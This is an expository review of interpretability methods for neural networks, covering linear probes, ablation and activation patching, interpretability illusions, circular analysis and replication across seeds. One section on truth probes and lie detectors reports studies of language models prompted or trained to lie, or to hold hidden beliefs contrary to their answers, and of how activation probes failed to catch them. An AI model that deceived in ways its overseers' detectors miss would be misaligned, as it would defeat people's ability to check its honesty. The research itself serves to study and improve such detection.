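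An object-recognition network could also carry information about number just because nothing in its training removed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a common error in which researchers' claims don't match what they measured, such as when they treat a linear probe's ability to decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it. To find out whether the network uses the concept, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the concept from the activations.

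### How many examples does a comparison need?

Most useful claims about probes are comparisons, such as between two layers, between a trained and an untrained network, or between real and random labels. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much data such comparisons need. It uses McNemar's test, which considers only the test items that exactly one of the two probes gets right and checks whether one probe is right on significantly more of them.

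One example compared probes for tense on BERT with probes on GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. BERT's advantage was usually three to five points. A test set of 1,024 sentences gave less than the usual target of 80% power to detect this difference, but 4,096 sentences were enough. For BERT and a deliberately damaged copy, which differed by about 13 points, 256 sentences were enough.

A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose exactly one of two probes is right on 15% of the test items. To detect a three-point difference in accuracy with 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05, a study needs about 1,300 items. To detect a one-point difference, it needs about 11,800. Many differences between neighbouring layers are one point or less.

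Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the training set, but it miscounts the probes a computer could represent. A linear probe on BERT has 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, so there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes. The formula uses 2³² × 769 instead. With that count and the results of a small pilot study, it gives about 325,000 training sentences for BERT and GloVe. With the correct count it would give more than 100 million, which is no help in planning a study. Their simulations of power don't depend on the formula.

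### Do probes for truth detect truth?

Researchers have worked hard to build a reliable probe for truth because it could reveal when a language model's output contradicts what the model represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reconstructed an earlier method. That method trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects, such as animals, cities and companies, and tested them on a subject left out of training. The probes were right about 82% of the time on scientific facts.

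The researchers then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the results for three layers of LLaMA 30b.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The further training included the original, affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Even then, the probes did little better than guessing.

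Accuracy below 50% means the probes tended to give reversed answers. A probe that detected whether the words in a statement usually go together would do this, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "doesn't". Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that coincide with truth in such datasets, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". These are hard to rule out because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are commonly believed.

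They also tested a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the statement and its negation. The first term makes the two outputs add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. But a probe that gives 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one also minimises the formula. This is nearly what happened in the fourth layer from the end, where the average outputs were 0.990 and 0.012. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, although the researchers had rescaled the activations to hide which statements were negated.

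A probe can fail to generalise even when the model represents truth. Suppose one direction in the activations separates true from false statements of every kind, while a stronger direction does so for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will rely mostly on the stronger direction and give reversed answers for negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement favours the first direction. *Truth is universal*, a 2024 response to this problem, reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements.

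Later work found that the problem depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Someone who chose a layer only by its accuracy on affirmative statements could therefore have picked an early layer, where the probe fails on negated ones.

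Some transfer results are hard to explain by wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that use only the words of each statement. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the probes reached 97% accuracy on Spanish-English translations, and the wording classifier reached 49%. But when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier scored 0%, because the numbers that make one kind of statement true make the other false. The probe on a 13-billion-parameter model scored 7%, much as if it too had learned which numbers make a statement true. The probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%.

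By 2026, researchers were mostly testing how far truth probes generalise. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evaluations from 2025 that found probes transferred poorly to new datasets and were sensitive to paraphrases and typos. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lies did not. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. This shows that those domains share a direction, but not that it would work on a domain left out of training.

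Lies are a harder test for a probe because the model's output differs from the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. The test is easier when honest and dishonest answers come from different prompts, because a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers call for training data in which truth varies independently of such confounds.

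Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their answers, both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on the model's output probabilities. The fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

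## Does the network use what it encodes?

A probe can succeed even if no later part of the network uses the information it reads. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers intervene by changing some of the activations while the network is running and observing the effect on the output. This can provide evidence of use that correlation can't. But an intervention can have no effect even when the network relies on what it removed, or it can affect the output by a route that the network never normally takes.

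### Six kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a unit | Holds one unit at a fixed value, usually zero | The output depends on that unit |
| Ablating a group | Holds many units at fixed values | The output depends on the group, though perhaps not on each member |
| Removing a direction | Deletes the part of the activations that lies along a probe's direction | The output depends on something along that direction |
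| Swapping activations | Inserts activations from another input | Those activations carry a difference between the inputs that matters to the output |
| Steering | Adds a multiple of a direction to the activations | The direction is able to change the output |
| Penalising selectivity | Trains a new network with a penalty on selective units | Selective units affect how well the network learns |

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates swapping, also called activation patching, with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores the activations of one part of the model for this sentence, then inserts them while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

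Swapping a whole component has the advantage of inserting values that the model really produces. Ablation has no natural replacement value, and the choice of value affects the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that holding a unit at its average activation did more damage than holding it at zero.

Steering, which El-Shangiti and colleagues used on counting, gives the weakest evidence about what a network normally uses. Steering along a direction can change the output even if the network's activations never vary along that direction in normal operation.

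### Do networks need class-selective units?

The longest dispute about use concerns units that respond most strongly to one class of object. Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units with the highest class selectivity index are also the most important. They removed units one at a time from networks trained on handwritten digits, on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and on ImageNet. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

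One reason may be that the test measures overall performance. A highly selective unit is nearly inactive for most classes, so setting it to zero has little effect on most images, and overall performance may barely change even if the unit matters for a single class.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore looked at each class separately. They agreed that removing any one unit leaves overall accuracy about the same, but found significant damage to particular classes. If an ablation reduced accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes from 80% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 percentage points, and gains in other classes could offset even that. However, Leavitt and Morcos note that the damaged class was not always the one the unit preferred, so a unit's preference is an unreliable guide to what it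 does.

Leavitt and Morcos also object that ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn selective units, because it removes them from a network that learned to work with them. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, they instead changed what the network was trained to minimise:

loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the results were:

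- With no penalty, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%.
- With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%.
- With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty.
- With α = 5, which rewards selectivity, accuracy fell to about 25%.

Reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 caused no loss of accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

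A network could satisfy the penalty without becoming meaningfully less selective, either by adding a constant to every activation, which lowers the index, or by moving the selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for both. The penalty also lowered selectivity on a second measure, and it changed the activations even under a comparison that ignores constants and linear mixing. The most selective mixture they could find also became less selective as the penalty grew, although the decrease was smaller in the last two convolutional layers. So these networks can classify images well with little class selectivity in most of their layers.

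Class-selective units that a trained network doesn't need may still matter earlier in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that selectivity in ResNet-50 rises sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training images) and then falls in all but the last of the network's four modules. They ablated filters at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and middle modules, ablating selective filters generally did more damage early in training than later.

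Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty (α = −20) to those modules. Networks penalised from the start were clearly less accurate than unpenalised ones, but networks penalised only from the second epoch did about as well. They conclude that class-selective units help at the very start of training and are mostly leftovers after that.

The ablations support a weaker version of this claim. In the early and middle modules, removing selective filters did more damage early in training than later, but it always did less damage than removing random filters, even in the first epochs. A strong penalty might also disrupt an untrained network whatever it penalises, so a penalty of similar strength on an unrelated property would be a useful comparison. In the last module, removing selective filters did more damage than removing random ones throughout training, as we might expect so close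 to the output.

All these units prefer classes that the network was trained to identify. If a network can often work without such units, finding units that prefer a particular number is weak evidence that it uses number, which it was not trained to report.

### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a test of use for properties that a probe can read. They applied it to the last layer of BERT, from which the model predicts words:

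1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe used. For a single direction w of length 1, this replaces the activations h with h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label, to within one percentage point.
4. Predict words from the remaining activations and see how far accuracy falls.

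BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. Removing hundreds of directions would damage almost any model, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. If this did as much damage, they did not count the result as evidence that BERT used the encoded information. The table shows their results when BERT could see the word it was predicting. Before any removal, it predicted that word correctly 94% of the time.

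| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
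| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but apparently unused. A probe could find where phrases start and end, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. By contrast, removing grammatical relations lowered the word prediction score by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82, so most of the damage came from leaving the model with only 30 dimensions.

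The conclusions also depend on the task. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point instead of raising it. Removing grammatical relations now lowered accuracy exactly as much as removing random directions, so by the researchers' rule this test gave no evidence that BERT used those relations.

Elazar and colleagues report that a property's probe accuracy was almost unrelated to its importance, with a rank correlation of 0.085 (p = 0.87). With only six properties, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. If importance is instead measured as the damage from removing a property beyond that of random removal, which is fairer, the figures in the table give a correlation of 0.58, which is also not significant. The case of phrase boundaries shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee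 use, but six properties are too few to show how well probe accuracy predicts importance.

The procedure might also remove other information that goes with the property. To check this, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Word accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. This suggests that removing grammatical relations also removed much other information, although retraining may account for some of the recovery for the other properties.

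The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and only from one layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

### Causal tests of number units

In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) tested whether later number learning builds on the number units that appear without number training. They further trained an object-recognition network to name the number of dots in a picture, from one to nine. Its accuracy rose from 13.1%, close to the 11% expected from guessing, to 99.6%.

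About 6% of the units in the last hidden layer were number-selective before this training. Only 2.9% of those units, or about 0.2% of the layer, were still selective for the same number afterwards. Accuracy was 99.7% when Mistry and colleagues disconnected these persistent units from the output, but fell to 25% when they disconnected all the others instead.

They conclude that the original number units are not critical for naming numbers. But the layer has about 25,000 units, so 0.2% is only about 50, and removing 50 at random would probably make no difference either. To judge how special the persistent units are, we would need to know how well the network does with only 50 random units. The 25% is also well above chance, and the output layer had not been retrained to work with so few inputs, so the units may carry more information than this figure suggests.

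The stronger evidence against a stable foundation is that so few units kept their preferred number. But this result also depends on the selection rule, which again required that the other conditions have no significant effect. When Mistry and colleagues dropped that requirement, 13.6% of the units kept their preferred number, and almost all the rest changed to a different one.

Truong's 2024 pruning study also found that number-detector units were not critical. But the study examined how the population represents number, so it is evidence about which units carry the information, and less directly about what the network does with it. Similarly, Brandes and colleagues report that Chapalain and colleagues could not decode number from realistic images better than chance when they used units selected with dot pictures.

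None of these studies shows whether an object-recognition network uses number, and it is not obvious what would, because such a network outputs only the names of objects. If a researcher trains a second network to compare numbers of dots, as Nasr and colleagues did, and then silences the number units, the comparisons may well fail, but that would show only that the second network uses the units. To show that the first network uses them, a researcher would have to find that silencing them changes how it names objects, for example by making it confuse things that usually come singly with things that come in groups.

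### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose a tiny network takes an input of 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The network uses both copies, but the table shows what a researcher would find.

| Intervention | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
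| Swap in A's value from the other input | 1 | 1 |

Ablating either unit alone has no effect, so someone who tested units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Ablating both shows that it needs at least one of them. Swapping makes A appear to matter when the input is 0 but not when it is 1, so a researcher who tries only one direction could report either result.

Larger networks can spread a concept over many units, so that removing any one of them has little effect. Suppose a network averages 20 noisy copies of the same signal, with independent noise, and classifies 93.3% of inputs correctly. If it averages whatever copies remain, its accuracy falls to 92.8% after one is removed, 85.6% after ten and 63.1% after 19. An experiment on single units could easily miss a fall of half a percentage point. This may explain why ablating the unit that tracked whether Amazon reviews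 were favourable had equivocal effects, as Leavitt and Morcos report.

Self-repair is harder to detect because the backup is inactive until the main component fails. Suppose instead that B is 1 only when the input is 1 and A is 0. In normal operation, A copies the input and B is always 0, so A alone determines the output. But if a researcher sets A to 0 when the input is 1, B becomes 1 and the output stays the same.

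Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others that found this kind of backup in large language models. When the researchers ablated one component, later ones became active. Researchers can control for this by holding the later components at their normal values during the ablation. In the example, keeping B at 0 while setting A to 0 makes the output 0, which shows what A normally does. The usual ablation instead tests whether the network can manage without A.

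### Effects from directions the network does not use

The opposite error is to find an effect where there was no use. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers swap activations along a single direction instead of swapping a whole component. Their example is a network with three hidden units:

- h₁ copies the input x, but its weight to the output is 0, so it is disconnected.
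- h₂ is always 0, but its weight to the output is 2. It is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never does.
- h₃ copies x, and its weight to the output is 1.

The output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x, and all of it comes through h₃. Now let the input be 1, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1), and swap in values from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The swap formula is

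new activations = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

where h and h′ are the activations for the two inputs and v is the direction, here (1, 1, 0)/√2. The new activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly what swapping h₃ would give, although the network normally sends nothing through either h₁ or h₂. The difference between the inputs comes from h₁, the effect on the output comes from h₂, and the swap connects them.

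A search for the direction that best changes the output can find such combinations. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences like the earlier example in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink. The model completes these with the name that appears only once. An earlier study had found that the model relies on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that one part of a particular block, the MLP, contributes almost nothing to this signal. The MLP expands the activations to 3,072 numbers and then reduces them to 768, so at least three quarters of the directions inside it cannot affect anything later in the network.

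The researchers swapped activations between sentences that had the names in opposite orders. They measured how far the swap reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one, and how often it changed the model's answer. A reduction of more than 100% means that, on average, the log-odds favored the wrong name.

| Activations swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
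| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that swapping activations along one direction in an MLP layer had a large effect on the model's output, although swapping the whole layer had none. Most of that effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output. They call this an interpretability illusion. By contrast, they found that the direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output, does carry the signal.

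The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing weights that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it can also work through a dormant route.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Some of them helped develop the search method that Makelov and colleagues had used. They argue that natural activations nearly always vary partly along disconnected directions, so a direction with a disconnected part can still be a faithful description of the network.

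To show this, they apply the test to h₃ in the three-unit network. Swapping h₃ gives an output of 5, but they get only 1.8 after removing its disconnected part, so the test would reject the one direction that everybody accepts. However, they don't rescale the remaining part to length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping along the line that contains this part, which gives 5. Doing so also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because the network has only one output, and swapping everything it depends on must transfer the whole output. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

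Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would treat as a failure to find anything. They also note that a large reduction in preference need not affect behaviour. If the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it would fall by about 50%. That is true, but GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1, and cutting the log-odds by 46.7% would reduce them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since three like it could change the answer.

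The two groups disagree more about the label than about the model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the share of answers that changed reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they too conclude that the MLP carries hardly any of the signal. They also found a naturally occurring case of information spread over several parts. Swapping along a direction in any single attention head of the most important block changed no answers, and swapping in the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20%.

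### Mappings flexible enough to fit any network

Some causal claims concern a whole algorithm, such as "find which name is repeated, then output the other one". To test such a claim, researchers look for a mapping from the network's activations to the steps of the algorithm. They swap the activations assigned to one step between two inputs and check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of matches is called interchange accuracy.

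Most studies allow only linear mappings, but the theory doesn't require them to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. Roughly, a flexible enough mapping can compute the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and output new activations that make the network produce the required output.

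On the task with two names, flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random weights. They also fitted the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training. So a perfect score can come entirely from the mapping. This is the causal counterpart of the argument that a perfect probe would do equally well on any network.

Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem but assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, which is not always true. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. They found, however, that simpler mappings were enough to reach a perfect score as training progressed. As with probes, comparing trained and random networks using the same kind of mapping is therefore more informative than reporting one high score.

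### Controls for a causal claim

The most basic control is a matched random intervention. To interpret the ablation of 50 number units, a researcher would ablate 50 random units from the same layer, repeat this perhaps 999 times, and rank the original result among the random ones. The random units should be about as active as the number units, since zeroing a unit that is nearly always off has little effect. In steering experiments, the random vectors should be the same size as the original steering vector.

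A direction found by searching for the largest effect needs a stricter control than random directions, because almost any random direction will have a smaller effect. The researcher should repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, or with the concept labels shuffled, and compare the best result from that search with the original one.

A dose-response test varies the size of the intervention. Morcos and colleagues removed more and more units, in ten random orders, and plotted accuracy. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks that had learned real ones, a difference that a single ablation might have missed. With steering, adding the usual difference in activations between four and five dots should raise the network's answer by about one, and adding twice that should raise it by about two. Very large additions are hard to interpret because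 they take the activations outside their normal range. A smooth response doesn't rule out a dormant route, since the three-unit network's output rises in exact proportion to the swap.

Silencing number units should also impair judgements of number more than judgements of total area. If it impairs both equally, the units are probably not specific to number. The two tasks need to be about equally difficult for the intact network, because any damage will impair a task more if the network could barely do it before. Silencing units that respond to area should impair judgements of area more than judgements of number. Results for each class or number are more useful than an overall average, as the dispute about class-selective units showed.

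Finally, researchers should state in advance what result they expect. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos criticise the field for rarely specifying which outcomes would count for or against a hypothesis. Researchers must also test the prediction on inputs they didn't use to find the units or direction. Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues for finding a direction using a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair.

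Predicting a particular wrong answer is a much harder test than predicting that performance will get worse. Suppose a network names the number of dots in a picture, from one to nine, and a researcher swaps the supposed number signal from a picture of six dots into a picture of three. If the signal does encode number, the network should answer "six". If the swap merely disrupted the network and its wrong answers were spread evenly, "six" would come up one time in eight. The probability of getting the predicted number in at least 10 of 20 such swaps would then be about 0.00005. Real errors tend to fall close to the correct number, so the researcher should use random swaps to measure how often each answer occurs by chance.

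## Does the finding hold on new data, in new networks and under other analysis choices?

A prediction about new inputs is a fair test because the researcher can't have chosen the units to fit those inputs. Researchers often don't test tuning curves this way. Nasr and colleagues, for example, used the same 336 images to choose their number units and to plot the units' tuning curves.

### Choosing units and measuring them on the same images

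Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call it "double dipping" when researchers use the same data to choose units and then to measure them. Data always contain noise, so any rule for choosing units will partly select noise that happens to fit the rule. The same noise is present when the chosen units are measured, and it biases the result toward the effect they were chosen for.

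If a unit doesn't respond to number at all, the highest of its 16 average activations is still typically about 1.8 standard errors above their mean, so the unit will seem to have a preferred number. A noise unit that only just passes the ANOVA for number will have a higher peak, about 2.6 standard errors above the mean. The peak disappears on new images because the unit's expected response to its "preferred" number is the same as to any other.

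The published curves are averages over many units. Zhang and Wu describe pooling the units that share a preferred number and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes a chance peak look as tall as a real one, but the shape is still informative. In pure noise, the average for every non-preferred number is about 0.1 standard errors below the mean, regardless of its distance from the preferred number, so the pooled curve is a spike with flat sides.

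Nasr and colleagues' curves fell off gradually, so something besides noise must make the responses to neighbouring numbers similar. It could be number, but it could also be area, edges or crowding, because pictures of 12 dots resemble pictures of 14 dots in these features more than they resemble pictures of 30. A unit that responds to any of these features will also have a graded curve.

The flat sides also depend on how the researcher sorts the units. In one simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 noise channels random responses to seven conditions. They assigned each channel to whichever of seven smooth curves fitted it best, then averaged the channels in each group. The averages showed smooth and highly significant tuning. A graded fall-off is therefore evidence against noise only if the researcher did not use smoothness to choose or sort the units.

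The remedy is to select units on one set of data and measure their tuning on another. A researcher with brain recordings has to divide them, which reduces statistical power, but a researcher studying a network can generate as many new images as needed with the same program. The researcher uses the first set to choose the units and record their preferred numbers, then plots the tuning curves from the second set without changing those preferences. About one noise unit in 16 will peak at the same number again by chance, which is the baseline for the share of units that keep their preference.

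Selection has to happen after the data are divided. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise, using brain scans of people who judged either whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They first used all the data to select voxels that differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when random numbers replaced the scans. When the researchers kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task but only to about 75% for the kind of object.

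A researcher makes the same mistake by using every sentence in a dataset to find the 100 units most related to truth, and only then splitting the sentences to train and test a probe. With cross-validation, which repeats the split several times, the researcher has to select the units again for each split, using only the training sentences.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. In another simulation, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. Kriegeskorte and colleagues located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction, and then used the same data to compare A with B. They found a significant difference in 20 of 100 runs at a threshold of 0.05, although no true difference existed. The correction limits how often the search finds a region where there is none, but the search still tends to select voxels in which noise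 happened to raise the response to A.

Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or affected a minor result.

### What a replication can change

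New images are only one of the things a replication can vary.

| What changes | What a repeated result argues against |
|---|---|
| Images from the same program | The result was luck with particular images |
| A different kind of image | It depends on one image format |
| The seed | It was an accident of one training run |
| The architecture | It is a quirk of one design |
| The training set | It depends on one collection of examples |
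| The analyst | It depends on one person's choices |

A confound will survive replication on new images from the same program, because those images contain it too. It is also best to change one thing at a time. Brandes and colleagues used new pictures, newly trained networks and a much larger sample, so we can't tell from their low counts of selective units alone which change mattered.

Testing more units in the same network does not replicate a finding, because those units come from the same random initialization and training run. Treating them as independent is pseudoreplication, an error that Lazic (2010) describes in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. Counting several measurements of one animal as several animals is the same error. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of papers made this error and another 36% may have.

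In Zhang and Wu's comparison, 9.6% of units were selective in the trained network and 12.8% in the untrained one. If every unit were an independent observation, these percentages would be 14 standard errors apart. But for a claim about networks of this kind, the sample is two networks. If the percentage had a standard deviation of three points across seeds, the difference between one trained and one untrained network would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, which is more than the observed difference of 3.2 points.

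### Networks that differ only in their seed

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained two small image networks ten times each, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. Copies of the same design were almost equally accurate, ranging from 84.4% to 85.9% for one design and from 77.6% to 79.0% for the other.

The researchers then showed each copy 1,000 images and measured how different its activations were for every pair of images, which gave 499,500 distances per layer. Two copies count as similar if their distances correlate across image pairs, so the comparison doesn't require matching individual units between copies. The copies agreed closely in the first layer, but agreement fell with depth. In the layer with the lowest agreement, two copies shared only 44% of the variance in their distances for the first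 design and 71% for the second. In ten copies of AlexNet, the lowest figure was 62%. For the small networks, changing the seed made about as much difference as training on entirely separate photographs of the same categories.

The networks differed mostly in how they arranged images within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the ten categories and compared only the distances between those averages, shared variance in the last layer of the first design rose from 44% to 88%. Training to name objects seems to fix the distances between categories but leave the arrangement of individual images fairly free. These networks don't learn to name numbers, so their representation of number may well vary more between seeds than their representation of categories does. A single network can't show whether it does, and Cho and colleagues' comparison of 20 AlexNets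 is much better suited to finding out.

Language models are more expensive to train, so researchers often study a single published copy. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the copies. They argue that claims about a training procedure need several seeds, while claims about one trained model do not. Claims of emergence are nearly always about the procedure, such as "predicting missing words produces a unit for sentiment" rather than "this copy of BERT has a unit for sentiment".

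Their main example is gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how closely a system's choices for 60 occupations followed the actual proportions of men and women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across copies trained with different random seeds. They then trained each copy a little further on text with randomly swapped pronouns, and the range dropped to about 0.0 to 0.4. Someone who compared an original copy at 0.1 with a retrained one at 0.4 would have concluded that the extra training made the bias worse. Between each copy and its own retrained version, however, the correlation fell by an average of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

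To get such p-values, Sellam and colleagues use a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations in the same way.
3. Compute the average result for this sample of seeds and occupations. To compare each copy with its own retrained version, use the same draws for both.
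4. Repeat 1,000 times. The p-value for an improvement is the share of repetitions in which the difference goes the wrong way.

Both the seeds and the test items need to be resampled. The researchers also tested whether training from scratch on the swapped text reduced bias more than the short extra training did. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132, so the evidence for a larger reduction was weak. A study of number should likewise resample both networks and pictures. Testing one network on thousands of pictures can give a precise result for that network but almost no evidence about others.

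Testing even a few seeds helps. If an effect appears in the only network tested, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of such networks that lack it is 95%. That limit falls to 45% if the effect appears in all five networks tested, 26% if it appears in all ten, and 11% if it appears in all 25.

### When the analysis tool has a seed of its own

A sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights, so its features can change even when the language model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired features from one autoencoder with features from the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched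 those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Overlap fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training. Overlap was also higher for an older type of autoencoder, trained with a penalty on the total activity of its features.

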